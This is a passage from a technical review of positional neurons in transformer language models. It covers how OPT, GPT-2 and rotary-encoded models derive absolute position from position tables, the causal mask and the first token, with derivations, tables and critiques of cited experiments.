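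OPT has only one model of each size, so a given positional neuron in the OPT survey could be an accident of one training run. The GPT-2 study makes this less likely for at least some positional neurons, because the examples that Gurnee and colleagues plot are "universal" neurons, which have close counterparts in the other trained copies of GPT-2.

The focus on universal neurons may also explain why the surveys found positional neurons at different depths. OPT has a second stage of them in the upper two-thirds of the network, whereas in GPT-2 they cluster near the bottom. If the upper neurons differ from one training run to the next, a search for universal neurons would miss them. The models differ in other ways, including their training data, so this is only one possible explanation.

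### Why compute what the embedding could store?

Gurnee and colleagues were puzzled that these neurons exist, because GPT-2 and OPT each already have a table of learned position embeddings. Suppose a neuron's activation at position i is always a(i), whatever the text. The neuron then adds a(i) · v to the residual stream, where v is its value. Training could have added the same vector to entry i of the table instead, without using a neuron. The table would also be more consistent, since a real neuron's activation varies somewhat with the text.

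They noticed the same puzzle with neurons that detect a single token, because the token embedding could store whatever those neurons add. They suggest that these neurons extend the embedding, giving it more capacity. This explanation works less well for positions. In GPT-2, the token embeddings also serve as the output matrix, so anything added to them also affects the final scores. The position table is not reused this way, so there is less reason to store position information elsewhere.

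Positional neurons may be useful partly because they can add information about position after the first layers. A vector in the position table enters the residual stream before the first layer, so every attention head can respond to it, whereas the output of a neuron in the third layer reaches only later layers. If some information about position is useful later but would interfere with the first attention layers, a neuron can supply it after those layers. Neither survey tested this idea.

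### Later studies of GPT-2

Later work on individual neurons has not settled these questions. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed universal neurons through training in five copies of GPT-2 Small. By their criterion, 4.7% of neurons were universal a quarter of the way through training and 5.7% at three quarters. When they set the output of these neurons to zero one layer at a time, the first layer had by far the largest effect on the model's predictions. Gurnee and colleagues had found position neurons in the first three layers, and most of the neurons that detect single tokens, the most common universal type, in the first two. Either type could contribute to the first layer's effect, but the experiment cannot separate their contributions because Nandan and colleagues did not sort neurons by what they respond to.

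Other researchers have studied sparse autoencoders instead of neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to reconstruct a model's internal vectors from a few active units, or latents, each of which represents a direction in those vectors. Latents trained on the residual stream can show what information about position is present and how a different test might detect it, but not which neurons compute position, because the stream at any layer contains everything that earlier layers have added.

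*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports that one of the most frequently active latents in layer 8 of GPT-2 Small marks the first token of the context. It is active on about 30% of all tokens, but its activation is nearly always between 14.6 and 14.8 at the first token and usually much smaller elsewhere. The strength of the activation therefore identifies the first position very well. If we recorded only whether the latent was on or off, we would lose this information, and the latent would seem to fire on many ordinary tokens for no clear reason. The OPT survey would likewise miss the positional pattern of a neuron that is active everywhere but much more strongly in one part of the context.

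*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) describes another latent in layer 8 of GPT-2 Small that is active on 6% to 38% of tokens in the first 40 positions and almost never after that. At the midpoint of this range, 22%, it would score 0.029 in a 1,024-token context and so fail the OPT test. When the researchers apply the autoencoder to layer 6, the same latent is active on all of those early tokens. When they apply it to layer 4, a second latent shows the opposite pattern and is active on 99% to 100% of tokens after position 40, which looks a lot like a cut-off neuron in OPT. However, the autoencoder was trained only on layer 8 and reconstructs layer 4 very badly, leaving 77% of the variance unexplained, so the clean split could partly reflect this mismatch.

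### Could the text explain the pattern?

The strong positional neurons in OPT behave the same way on articles, maths problems and code, which have little in common. This is the main argument against the explanation that neurons firing near the start of a text are responding to typical opening content. Encyclopedia articles, for example, tend to open with a definition, and code files often open with a licence notice or a list of imports.

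This is a good argument for strong patterns. If a neuron's frequency at position 300 is exactly 1, the neuron was on at that position in every text in the sample, whichever of the three sources the text came from. It is very hard to think of a feature of content that could explain a strong oscillatory neuron, because the feature would have to appear and disappear at the same positions in Python scripts and in biographies, through all 2,048 tokens.

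The argument is much weaker for neurons that only just pass, because the score combines all three sources. Suppose a neuron is always on in the first half of code files and always off in the second half, but fires half the time on the other two sources, regardless of position. If each source supplies a third of the texts, the neuron fires 67% of the time in the first half and 33% in the second. This gives a score of 0.057, enough to count as positional, although the neuron may be responding to something more common near the top of a code file. Scoring each source separately would reveal such cases.

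Neurons could also track different kinds of position. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) distinguishes between latents that track distance from the start of the context and latents that track distance from the start of the current paragraph or sentence. These three distances are equal in the first sentence of a document and soon differ afterwards, so a unit that tracks position in the sentence could be mistaken for one that tracks position in the context only at the beginning. The researchers identified these latents by rank correlation, which measures how steadily activation rises or falls with distance. This would miss an oscillatory neuron, whose activation rises and falls many times, so neither their test nor mutual information can fully replace looking at the activation curves.

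The first position is the most ambiguous because many models start every context with the same special token, the BOS token. Voita and colleagues excluded this token when they searched for neurons that detect particular tokens, because it accounted for most of the activations of many neurons. Gurnee and colleagues counted 105 neurons that respond to it. Such a neuron might detect the token or the position, which always occur together in ordinary text. Putting a BOS token in the middle of a text, or leaving it out at the start, would separate them.

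For positions after the first, one way to break the link between position and content is to shuffle the tokens within each text. A neuron that detects lists of imports would then lose its preference for early positions, while a neuron that follows the position index should keep its curve. Using texts made of randomly chosen tokens also removes the subject matter. With either method, a curve that survives is strong evidence that the neuron responds to position. A lost curve is harder to interpret, because models never see such text in training and the unusual input could be the cause.

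Offset text, which starts partway through a document, avoids this problem. For example, the 700th token of an article might become token 1. The text is still ordinary prose, but it lacks the usual opening, and each remaining token's index is 699 lower. A positional neuron should fire at the same indices as before, whereas a neuron that detects openings should stay off. The test would take no more compute than the original survey.

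Neither Voita and colleagues nor Gurnee and colleagues report a control of this kind. The problem of openings is more serious if the texts begin where the documents begin, and Voita and colleagues do not specify whether theirs do. The GPT-2 study may have included a rough version of the offset test by accident. Gurnee and colleagues divided their text into 512-token contexts to compare neurons between models, and if they split long documents instead of cutting them short, many of those contexts began in the middle of a document. They do not describe the data for the position test in enough detail to tell whether it included such contexts.

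## How neurons come to read position: derivations and training experiments

A neuron can switch on at position 200 and off at position 400 only if its input vector changes between the two positions. In OPT and GPT-2, the table of position embeddings is an obvious source of this change. In a model without such a table, the only source is the causal mask. The two sources seem to favour different kinds of neuron.

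### From a position table to an oscillatory neuron

Let e be the embedding of a token and p_t the position embedding for index t. If we leave out attention and layer normalization, a neuron with key k and bias b computes the following before ReLU:

k·e + k·p_t + b

The first term depends only on the token and the second only on its position. Suppose that the second term traces a wave as t increases:

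k·p_t = A·cos(2πt/P − φ)

Here A is the height of the wave, P is the number of positions in one cycle, and φ sets where the peaks fall. Ignoring the token for now, the neuron fires wherever the cosine is above −b/A. With no bias, that is half of all positions. A negative bias leaves only a range around each peak, and to make the neuron fire at a share s of positions, training has to set

b = −A·cos(πs)

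For a neuron that is on at one tenth of positions, πs is 18 degrees and b = −0.951A. If P is 400, the neuron is on for 40 positions and off for 360, and this cycle repeats about five times over OPT's 2,048-token context.

Changing φ by 36 degrees shifts every range by 40 positions. Ten neurons with phases of 0, 36, 72, ..., 324 degrees therefore cover the whole cycle without gaps or overlaps. The ten oscillatory neurons in the second layer of the 125-million-parameter OPT model have a very similar arrangement, which requires only one wave and ten keys that differ in phase.

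The token's own contribution, k·e, makes firing depend less sharply on position. Suppose k·e is normally distributed across tokens, with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1A. The table shows how often two neurons would then fire at different points of the cycle.

| Distance from the peak | Set to fire at 1/10 of positions (b = −0.951A) | Set to fire at half of positions (b = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 69% | 100% |
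| 18° | 50% | 100% |
| 36° | 8% | 100% |
| 84° | 0% | 85% |
| 96° | 0% | 15% |
| 180° | 0% | 0% |

The neuron with wide ranges still behaves almost like a switch, with some uncertainty near the edges. The narrow one never fires on more than 69% of tokens, because even at the peak its input exceeds the threshold by only 0.049A. For a strong oscillatory neuron with narrow ranges to fire on essentially every token at its peak, k·e could vary by no more than about 1% of A, so its key must be almost perpendicular to the token embeddings. Neurons that meet this condition less well would show the weak patterns that Voita and colleagues also found.

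### The shape of real position tables

GPT-2's table of position vectors contains a wave. *GPT-2's positional embedding matrix is a helix* (Yedidia, 2023) applies principal component analysis, which finds the few directions along which a set of vectors varies most, to the table of GPT-2 Small. Each position has a vector of 768 numbers, but three directions account for about 90% of the variance, and the positions form a helix when plotted along them. The helix was clear in eight of the nine versions of GPT-2 that Yedidia examined, and the exception was GPT-2 XL, the largest.

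A helix gives a neuron more than a wave. Choose coordinates so that the helix winds around the third axis, with p_t = (R·cos ωt, R·sin ωt, ct). A key with weights k₁, k₂ and k₃ in these coordinates then gives

k·p_t = A·cos(ωt − φ) + k₃ct, with A = R·√(k₁² + k₂²)

The key's direction within the first two coordinates sets the phase, so ten keys spaced 36 degrees apart give the ten shifted neurons. A key that points along the third axis gives a straight line instead, so its neuron switches at a single cut-off. Oscillatory neurons and neurons with one cut-off could thus read the same table and differ only in the direction of their keys.

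The other requirement, a key that depends little on the token, also looks achievable in GPT-2 Small. In a reply under the post, Yedidia reported that the token embeddings lie mostly outside the three directions the helix occupies. The token's identity would therefore have little effect on a key confined to those directions.

Deeper layers add a lot to the vector, but the helix does not disappear immediately. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) shows a clear helix in GPT-2's residual stream when averaged over many texts and over the model's intermediate layers. Neurons above the first layer could therefore use it too, but averaging over texts removes the variation from content that would blur the ranges of positions where a neuron fires.

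The real tables depart from the ideal helix in several places. The first and last positions are outliers, and the first 100 or so seem to use partly different directions in OpenAI's models. When Yedidia left those positions out, three directions captured noticeably more of the variance. Gibson (2025) found that the lengths of GPT-2's position vectors are fairly stable after the first 100 positions, as a wave of constant height would require. They may still vary too much for a narrow neuron, because with the bias fixed at −0.951A, a 5% drop in the wave's height would stop the neuron from firing.

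Nobody has established why training produces a helix. One commenter on Yedidia's post suggested that it helps attention look back a fixed number of tokens. On a circle, rotating the vector for position t back by the angle Nω gives the vector for position t − N, for any t. A single set of attention weights could therefore find the token N places back anywhere in the text. Rotary encoding uses the same property of rotations. If the suggestion is right, the helix is mainly useful to attention, although neurons can also read it.

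*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) derives a parallel result for word embeddings. It shows that words such as years have sinusoidal components when the statistics of two words depend on the gap between them rather than on the particular years. It also finds these curves in real embeddings. The derivation does not cover position tables, but text has a similar symmetry, since how two tokens relate depends much more on the distance between them than on their absolute positions.

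### The trouble with OPT

The evidence for a helix comes from GPT-2, but the ten neurons were found in the 125-million-parameter OPT model. *Giving LLMs too much RoPE* (Luo and Love, 2025) compared the position vectors within each model's table by cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two vectors point the same way. If the vectors lie on a circle, their similarity rises and falls regularly with the distance between positions. Every size of GPT-2 shows this pattern, as does the 350-million-parameter OPT model. The 125-million-parameter OPT model and the larger OPT models tested do not.

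The simple derivation therefore does not carry over directly to the model it seems to explain well, though it may still be roughly right. If a circular component made up 5% of the squared length of each position vector, it would change the similarity between two vectors by at most 0.05 in either direction. That is easy to miss in a plot, but a key that points in the right direction could respond to the circular component and be unaffected by the other 95%. Luo and Love describe the similarities in the smallest OPT model as a decay with some oscillation.

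The neurons are also in the second layer, so their input includes the outputs of the first block's attention and feed-forward layers, which could contain a periodic signal that the table lacks. The signal does not have to be a sine wave, since any curve that crosses the neuron's threshold several times would work. A simple, direct check would be to multiply each of the ten keys by the average input vector at each position and plot the result.

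Other position tables have different patterns. Luo and Love found that a model with GPT-2's design has a different periodic pattern when trained on Python code, and that versions trained on neuroscience articles show only a weak decline in similarity over about the first 450 positions. *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders* (2026) compares two versions of an encoder, a model in which each token can attend to the whole text. In the version that keeps position and meaning in separate parts of the vector, two directions capture 94.1% of the variance of the position table, and both follow slow waves. In the ordinary version, the top two directions capture 23.4% and are dominated by rapid changes. Training therefore produces a smooth, low-dimensional wave in only some models, so researchers have to check for it in each one.

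### A clock made from the causal mask

Without a position table, the vectors entering the first layer contain no information about position, so all of it has to come from attention. Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, prove by construction that one attention head is enough.

Their head has identical attention keys for all tokens, so every score is the same and softmax spreads the weight evenly. At position t, the causal mask leaves t tokens to attend to, and each gets a weight of 1/t. Suppose that the BOS token at the start contributes a 1 to the head's output and all other tokens contribute 0. The weighted sum is then

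(1/t)·1 + (1/t)·0 + … + (1/t)·0 = 1/t

The head writes 1 at the first position, 0.1 at the tenth and 0.01 at the hundredth, whatever the text.

A neuron that receives this signal with a weight of 1 and a bias of −0.01 computes ReLU(1/t − 0.01), so it fires at positions 1 to 99. Reversing both signs gives ReLU(0.01 − 1/t), which fires from position 101 onwards. The OPT survey classed neurons with a single cut-off like these as having both extremes.

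This neuron cannot oscillate. The signal 1/t only ever falls, and multiplying it by a weight and adding a bias leaves a curve that only falls or only rises, so it crosses zero at most once. For a neuron to be on in the middle of the context and off on both sides, the model has to bend the signal first, using another neuron in an earlier layer. Write u for 1/t and let the earlier neuron compute m = ReLU(u − 0.0075). A later neuron that computes

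ReLU(u − 0.005 − 2m)

fires only between positions 100 and 200. Each further range needs two more bends, so five separate ranges would take nine of these helper neurons if they were all in one layer. A model with a helical table gets the same pattern from a single neuron. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) makes a related point in more general terms: the ability to compute 1/t is weaker than what a transformer can do with absolute position embeddings.

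The clock also loses resolution quickly, because its values at neighbouring positions differ by only 1/t − 1/(t+1), or roughly 1/t². If token content adds noise of about 0.001 to the neuron's input, that noise blurs a cut-off at position t over about 0.001·t² positions.

| Position t | Signal 1/t | Difference from next position | Blur of a cut-off here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.009 | Less than one position |
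| 100 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | About 10 positions |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.000001 | About 1,000 positions |

So a cut-off early in the text could be sharp, while one at position 1,000 would be spread over most of the context. Later layers could sharpen the signal by combining many heads and neurons, but they would have to recover very small differences.

This toy model shows what one head and one neuron can do with ideal weights, but real heads rarely attend evenly to everything. Kazemnejad and colleagues likewise prove only that suitable weights exist. They add that a feed-forward layer with enough neurons could turn 1/t into t, because a wide ReLU layer can approximate any function, but this gives no reason to expect that training finds such a layer.

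### Variance and similarity

Two other accounts also start from the fact that later tokens average over more of the text, but they do not require a marked first token or carefully chosen weights.

Chi, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models*, studied an untrained transformer with no position encoding. Its weights were random and frozen, and its inputs were random vectors rather than words. They trained a small separate network, called a probe, to predict each token's position from the transformer's vectors. The probe's average error was lower than the 128 positions that result from always guessing the middle of the 512-token sequence, and it fell as they added transformer layers.

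To explain this, they worked out how the output of an attention layer is distributed. The scores in a freshly initialized model are so close to each other that attention is nearly uniform. The layer's output at position m is then close to an average of m unrelated vectors, and averaging m unrelated quantities divides their variance by m. With d numbers per vector and initial weights of standard deviation σ, each number in the output has the variance

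d²σ⁴/m

Their simulations used d = 768 and σ = 0.02, so the variance of attention's contribution is about 0.094 at the first position, 0.00094 at the hundredth and 0.00018 at the last. The input vectors have a variance of 0.0004, so attention contributes much more than the token itself at the start of the text and less after about position 236.

The layer normalization that comes next does not necessarily erase this signal. Chi and colleagues show that it equalizes only the spread of the whole vector, so the variance of an individual coordinate can still depend on position.

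This account also explains why a model should find late positions harder to tell apart, since the variance levels off there. In an encoder such as BERT, every token attends to the entire text, so the variance is the same everywhere and provides no positional signal. Chi and colleagues also trained a full model without position encodings on web text. In its lowest layer, attention was still nearly uniform and the variance shrank with position, but higher layers departed from the theory.

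If a neuron's input is a random number with mean zero and standard deviation S/√m at position m, then without a bias the neuron fires half the time at every position. With a bias of 0.1S, it fires 54% of the time at position 1, 84% at position 100 and 98% at position 400. With a bias of −0.1S, it fires 46%, 16% and 2% of the time at those positions. A neuron with either bias therefore fires almost always or almost never at late positions, but about half the time at the start. This looks like the type of neuron in the OPT survey that reaches only one extreme. In a real model, the token's own embedding would weaken the effect because it does not shrink with position. Shrinking variance alone therefore does not easily produce a neuron that is on at every early position and off at every later one, unless a further layer combines many such neurons to estimate the variance.

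Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025), in *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, argue that variance is not enough to explain trained models and point to the similarity between vectors at nearby positions. This similarity can arise from averaging. If the inputs are perpendicular vectors of equal length, the average of the first s and the average of the first t (with s smaller than t) have a cosine similarity of √(s/t). The similarity is 0.95 for positions 10 and 11, 0.71 for positions 10 and 20, and 0.32 for positions 10 and 100.

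They measured how often the nearer of two earlier positions had the more similar vector, where 50% is chance. They trained small six-layer models on tasks such as adding numbers and reversing strings of digits:

| Task | Input embeddings (trained) | After layer 1 (untrained) | After layer 1 (trained) | After layer 6 (trained) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 48% | 99% | 95% | 85% |
| Reversal | 58% | 97% | 91% | 83% |
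| Indexing | 55% | 98% | 80% | 83% |
| Ordering | 56% | 98% | 89% | 76% |

The same measure applied to the variance fell much further after training, and in one example the order was reversed in the last layer. This is fairly good evidence that variance is not the only signal. But the inputs were at most 22 tokens long, and the formula above suggests that the similarity signal also fades with length, since it gives positions 1,000 and 1,001 a similarity of 0.9995.

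### Which signal could drive a single neuron

The three accounts are compatible, since one averaging head can produce all three effects at once, but the effects differ in how easily a feed-forward neuron could use them. A neuron that receives 1/t can compare it with a threshold. A change in variance only changes the probability that a neuron fires. Similarity is a relation between two vectors, and a feed-forward neuron receives one vector at a time, so it would need a fixed vector to compare with. An attention head compares vectors from different positions, so it could use similarity directly.

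The 1/t signal is the most natural of the three explanations for a neuron that switches at the same place in every text. It depends on something constant at the start of each context, which a BOS token provides. Chi and colleagues assumed that all inputs were random and different, which rules out this signal.

Trained models may also convert position into relative distance. Kazemnejad and colleagues proved that later attention layers can do this once a model has recovered t. If a query contains (1, −t) and a key at position i contains (i, 1), their inner product includes i − t. Kazemnejad and colleagues also compared the attention patterns of trained models by matching each head with its closest counterpart in another model. Models without position encodings were most similar to models with T5's relative encoding, which adds to each attention score a learned number that depends on the distance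 between the tokens. They were least similar to models with absolute or rotary encodings.

These models also performed well on longer inputs. Across ten tasks, Kazemnejad and colleagues typically trained on lengths up to 20 and tested on lengths up to 40, and models without position encodings matched or beat the best explicit method. So a model that can compute absolute position does not necessarily use it directly, and a neuron that responds to it might be an intermediate step in computing relative distance. But the attention comparison used small models on artificial tasks, and similar attention patterns can come from different mechanisms.

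### Language models trained without encodings

Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, tested whether ordinary language models need an encoding at all. They trained models of four sizes on part of the Pile, a large collection of English text, with contexts of 1,024 tokens. The alternatives were learned embeddings, fixed sine and cosine vectors, and ALiBi, which lowers attention scores in proportion to the distance between tokens. The figures are perplexities, where lower is better:

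| Parameters | No encoding | Learned | Sinusoidal | ALiBi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 22.15 | 22.04 | 21.49 | 19.94 |
| 350 million | 16.87 | 16.84 | 16.58 | 15.66 |
| 760 million | 14.29 | 14.21 | 14.04 | 13.53 |
| 1.3 billion | 13.10 | 13.05 | 12.93 | 12.51 |

Leaving out the positional encoding always raised perplexity, but only slightly. At 1.3 billion parameters, perplexity was 0.05 higher than with learned embeddings. The gap was 0.55 in the WikiText model that Geva and colleagues had studied, though changing the random seed can shift that model's perplexity by as much as 0.9. ALiBi, which encodes only relative distance, performed best in every setting.

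The gap to learned embeddings stayed at 0.04 or 0.05 for contexts of 256, 512 and 1,024 tokens and rose to 0.15 at 2,048. Haviv and colleagues describe these gaps as almost constant. We would expect the increase if late positions are hard to tell apart, but it is a single comparison and could be noise.

They also trained probes on each layer of the 1.3-billion-parameter models to predict a token's index from 0 to 1,023, and measured the average distance between the predicted and true positions. In the model without encodings, the probe started at chance. Within four layers it was more accurate than the probe on the ALiBi model, and by the middle of the network it was about as accurate as the one on the model with learned embeddings. In all models, accuracy dropped again in the final layers. The probe became less precise further into the text, which is consistent with both 1/t and shrinking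 variance.

A successful probe shows that positional information is present, so Haviv and colleagues also tested whether the model uses it. They shuffled the tokens before a randomly chosen token and measured how well the model predicted that token. The average loss rose from about 4 to about 11, close to the 12.5 that a uniform guess over the whole vocabulary would give. The model clearly depends on word order, but this result provides little evidence about absolute position, because shuffling the earlier tokens doesn't change the index of the token being predicted.

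Their best evidence for the role of the causal mask comes from masked language models, which fill in blanks and let every token attend to the whole text. Without a causal mask or a position encoding, such a model has no information about token order. In training on 128-token sequences, perplexity was 147.18 without an encoding, 4.06 with learned embeddings and 4.00 with ALiBi. Since ALiBi did as well as learned embeddings, these models need some information about order but not necessarily absolute position.

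### Positional neurons without a position table

Haviv and colleagues' probes used whole vectors, so they could not show whether individual neurons respond to position. Voita and colleagues suspected that these models encode position through positional neurons. They trained two 125-million-parameter models for 300,000 batches each on OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data. One model used OPT's usual learned positional embeddings, and the other had no positional encoding. They then searched both models for positional neurons using the same method as in their survey.

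The model without position encodings had many strong positional neurons, including ones that switch at a single cut-off. It had no oscillatory neurons, while the model with a position table did. We would expect this from the two derivations. A position table can supply a wave, which a single neuron can turn into many ranges of positions, whereas averaging under the causal mask gives a signal that only rises or only falls with position.

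The search may also have missed some neurons in the model without positional encodings. The averaging signal supports sharp cut-offs mainly at early positions, and the survey's threshold excludes neurons that fire only at the first few positions.

The experiment shows that positional neurons do not require a position table. It is weaker evidence that the model encodes position through these neurons. In the toy model, an attention head creates the position signal and the neuron only compares it with a threshold, so the information is in the residual stream before the neuron acts on it. The same could be true of a trained model, and finding neurons that respond to position would not show whether it is.

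### Oscillatory neurons appear late in training

Voita and colleagues also looked at the model with learned embeddings after 50,000, 150,000 and 300,000 batches. It had very strong positional neurons at all three points, but oscillatory ones only at 300,000. They concluded that learning absolute position requires longer training.

One possible reason is that the table itself has to develop first. Its vectors start out random, and a key cannot pick out a smooth wave until the vectors for neighbouring positions have become similar. A cut-off neuron's key only has to separate early positions from late ones on average, and the causal mask provides some of that difference from the start. Yedidia found helices in GPT-2 models that researchers at Stanford had trained on OpenWebText, so training on this data can produce them. Measuring the table at the three points would show whether the wave and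 the oscillatory neurons appear together, but Voita and colleagues do not report this.

Oscillatory neurons appeared late even in the model with a table, which complicates the comparison with the unencoded model. After 150,000 batches, neither model had any. The unencoded model may need more than 300,000 batches to form them, because it has to build its ranges out of several neurons across more than one layer. The result shows that oscillatory neurons form more slowly without a table, if they form at all.

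The amount of training also may not be the cause. OpenWebText contains about 3 billion tokens, compared with 180 billion for OPT. Training for 300,000 batches without repeating any text would limit each batch to about 10,000 tokens, or five full contexts, which is very small for a language model. The models therefore probably saw the same documents many times, and the repetition increased with longer training.

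These results all come from models of one size, apparently with one training run per condition. Oscillatory neurons appeared somewhere between 150,000 and 300,000 batches, but three measurements are too few to narrow that range, and the point could vary randomly between runs. A model could therefore lack oscillatory neurons because of how long it trained as well as how it was designed, which matters when comparing models of different sizes.

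## Absolute position in models with rotary encodings

The experiments on models without positional encoding show that a network can develop positional neurons without a position table. Most current models, however, use rotary encoding in their attention and gated units instead of ReLU in their feed-forward layers. Rotary encoding might remove the signal that positional neurons need, and gated units might prevent the OPT survey's method from detecting them.

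### How the index gets back in

Under rotary encoding, position enters an attention score only as the distance between the two tokens. Some heads follow distance almost exclusively. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*, found heads in Gemma, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 whose queries and keys, before rotation, are nearly the same for every token. The score between a query at position i and a key at position j is then a sum of waves:

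score(i, j) = Σ Aₗ · cos(θₗ(i − j) + φₗ)

Here θₗ is the angle per position for the *l*-th pair of coordinates, and Aₗ and φₗ are almost constant across tokens. In Qwen2.5-7B, some of these heads attend mainly to the previous token and others to tokens more than 500 places back. They do so even on randomly generated prompts.

Even in a head like this, the attention weights depend on absolute position. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, trace this to the softmax function, which divides by a sum over all the tokens that the query can see. If f(d) is the score at distance d, then

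weight(i, j) = exp(f(i − j)) / Zᵢ, with Zᵢ = exp(f(0)) + exp(f(1)) + … + exp(f(i − 1))

The numerator depends only on distance, but the causal mask adds one term to Zᵢ at each successive position. How far into the sequence this noticeably changes the attention weights depends on the head. The table shows the weight on the previous token for two simple heads. In the first, exp(f) halves with each step of distance, and in the second it is the same at every distance.

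| Position of the query | Head that favours nearby tokens | Head that attends evenly |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.286 | 0.333 |
| 5 | 0.258 | 0.200 |
| 10 | 0.250 | 0.100 |
| 100 | 0.250 | 0.010 |

The first head carries information about position only for about the first ten tokens. The second uses the same 1/t signal as the models without positional encodings, which is still possible with rotary encoding.

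A rotary model could also get absolute position from the first token (BOS). A token's distance from BOS is its absolute position minus one, so a head's score for BOS can vary with position. Suppose a head attends only to BOS and the current token, with a score of 2·cos(2πd/400) for BOS at distance d and a score of 0 for the current token. The weight on BOS then oscillates between 0.88 and 0.12 with a period of 400 positions, and a neuron that activates when this weight exceeds 0.5 would switch on and off with the same period. A rotary model could therefore have oscillatory neurons in principle, but there is no direct evidence that any trained model uses this mechanism.

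There is some evidence that rotary models track position across the whole context. Shi, Yin and Li (2026), in *Two Principles for Autoregressive Language Modeling*, trained small rotary models and measured how much attention depended on each speed of rotation. With 2,048-token contexts, the slowest rotations that still had a strong positional effect took roughly 2,650 to 3,530 tokens to complete a turn. With 4,096-token contexts, they took about 6,280. A rotation that takes a little longer than the context to complete a turn is well suited to measuring distances across all of it, but these results do not show that heads measure from the first token.

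### Measuring the leak

Ruscio and colleagues measured how much attention depends on absolute position in Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, using 64 Wikipedia passages of 256 tokens each. For each head, they sampled 4,000 pairs of tokens and tried to predict the attention scores in two ways. The baseline has a separate free parameter for every distance, so it can fit any relation between score and distance. The full model adds the positions i and j. The leakage is the extra share of variance that the full model explains:

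ΔR² = R²(full) − R²(baseline)

The baseline has to be this flexible because a straight line would fit a sum of cosines badly, and i and j could then account for some of the variation it missed. The position part of the model is much less flexible because, once distance is in the regression, i and j together add only one linear trend. The measure would therefore largely miss an effect that rises and falls with the index.

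The average ΔR² across heads was 0.014 in the 3-billion-parameter Llama, 0.015 in Qwen and 0.018 in Mistral. Absolute position explained less than 2% of the variance on average, but 24% in one Mistral head. In the 1-billion-parameter Llama, the average was 0.012 on natural text and between 0.011 and 0.013 on random tokens. The similar results on random tokens are good evidence that the effect does not come from subject matter or typical openings. The OPT survey lacked this kind of control.

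The leakage is largest at the start of the context. The table shows the average ΔR² by query position, with and without the causal mask.

| Query position | Llama-3.2-3B | Mask removed | Mistral-7B | Mask removed | Qwen-2.5-3B | Mask removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 0.296 | 0.114 | 0.313 | 0.161 | 0.254 | 0.050 |
| 6–12 | 0.080 | 0.090 | 0.070 | 0.078 | 0.065 | 0.015 |
| 13–25 | 0.032 | 0.036 | 0.036 | 0.033 | 0.027 | 0.005 |
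| 26–50 | 0.016 | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.003 |
| 201–256 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.001 |

Without the mask, every query attends to the same number of tokens, so the softmax sum no longer grows with position. Ruscio and colleagues therefore attribute the remaining leakage to position information in the residual stream. Over the whole context, removing the mask left 9% of the leakage in Qwen, 12% in Mistral and 35% in the 3-billion-parameter Llama (the share varies with model size).

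These percentages are uncertain because they conflict with the layer-by-layer figures that Ruscio and colleagues report. They found that the share was between 50% and 70% in every layer of Llama and rose from about 50% to about 90% through the layers of Mistral. An overall share cannot be lower than the lowest share in any layer, so the two sets of figures cannot describe the same quantity. Ruscio and colleagues do not explain the difference.

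It is also unclear whether the regression was fitted to the scores before softmax, as described in the paper. In the first layer, queries and keys come straight from the token embeddings, so removing the mask cannot change those scores, and 100% of the leakage should remain. But the reported share is about 50% in Mistral's first layer and no more than 30% in Qwen's. The regression may instead have used the attention weights after softmax, which the growing sum affects directly.

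The general pattern is that attention in these models depends on absolute position, mostly near the start, and that the mask contributes to this. I trust this pattern more than the split.

The BOS token is another possible explanation for the concentration at the start. As the first token, it is the key in a third of the possible query-key pairs for the first five queries. Attention to this token differs greatly from attention to other tokens, which may partly explain the straight-line trend.

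Ruscio and colleagues tested the role of BOS directly. Under the causal mask, the first token attends only to itself, so its vector at every layer depends only on its own embedding. In Llama and Mistral, that vector was identical across eight prompts at every layer they checked, and about 14 times as long as a typical vector later in the text. With the mask removed, replacing the BOS embedding in Llama with that of a random token reduced the remaining leakage for the first five queries from 0.115 to 0.068, or by 40%. However, removing the mask lets the first token attend to the whole text, so its vector is no longer fixed. The result therefore shows that the BOS embedding matters, but doesn't isolate the effect of the fixed vector.

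Ruscio and colleagues acknowledge that they have not explained the other 60%, that they removed the mask only from models trained with one, and that they have not linked the leakage to any effect on the models' behavior. They also measured only attention, and a neuron could respond strongly to position in a model whose attention scores barely depend on it, or the other way round.

### Gated neurons that detect the first token

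The clearest examples of position-sensitive neurons in gated models respond to the first token. These neurons help produce attention sinks, which are tokens that, whatever their meaning, receive a large share of attention from later tokens.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, placed each vocabulary item of seven Llama and Qwen models at the first position. Between 98.4% and 99.9% of the items caused extremely large values in a few coordinates of the residual stream, but the same items rarely did so at later positions. One or two early layers, mainly feed-forward ones, produce these values.

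A gated neuron computes

SiLU(g·x) · (u·x)

where g and u are its two sets of input weights, and SiLU(z) is close to z when z is large and positive. In the neurons responsible, g and u point in nearly the same direction, so the output grows roughly with the square of the input. Doubling the input from 5 to 10 raises the output from about 25 to about 100. Because the first token attends only to itself, the attention layer applies the same linear map to it in every text, and this map turns its vector towards the direction that the neurons amplify.

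Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, traced the large values in the first token's vector to individual neurons in Llama 2. After the first attention layer, a single neuron's gate weights perfectly separate first tokens from later ones. A neuron in a later layer then adds the large values.

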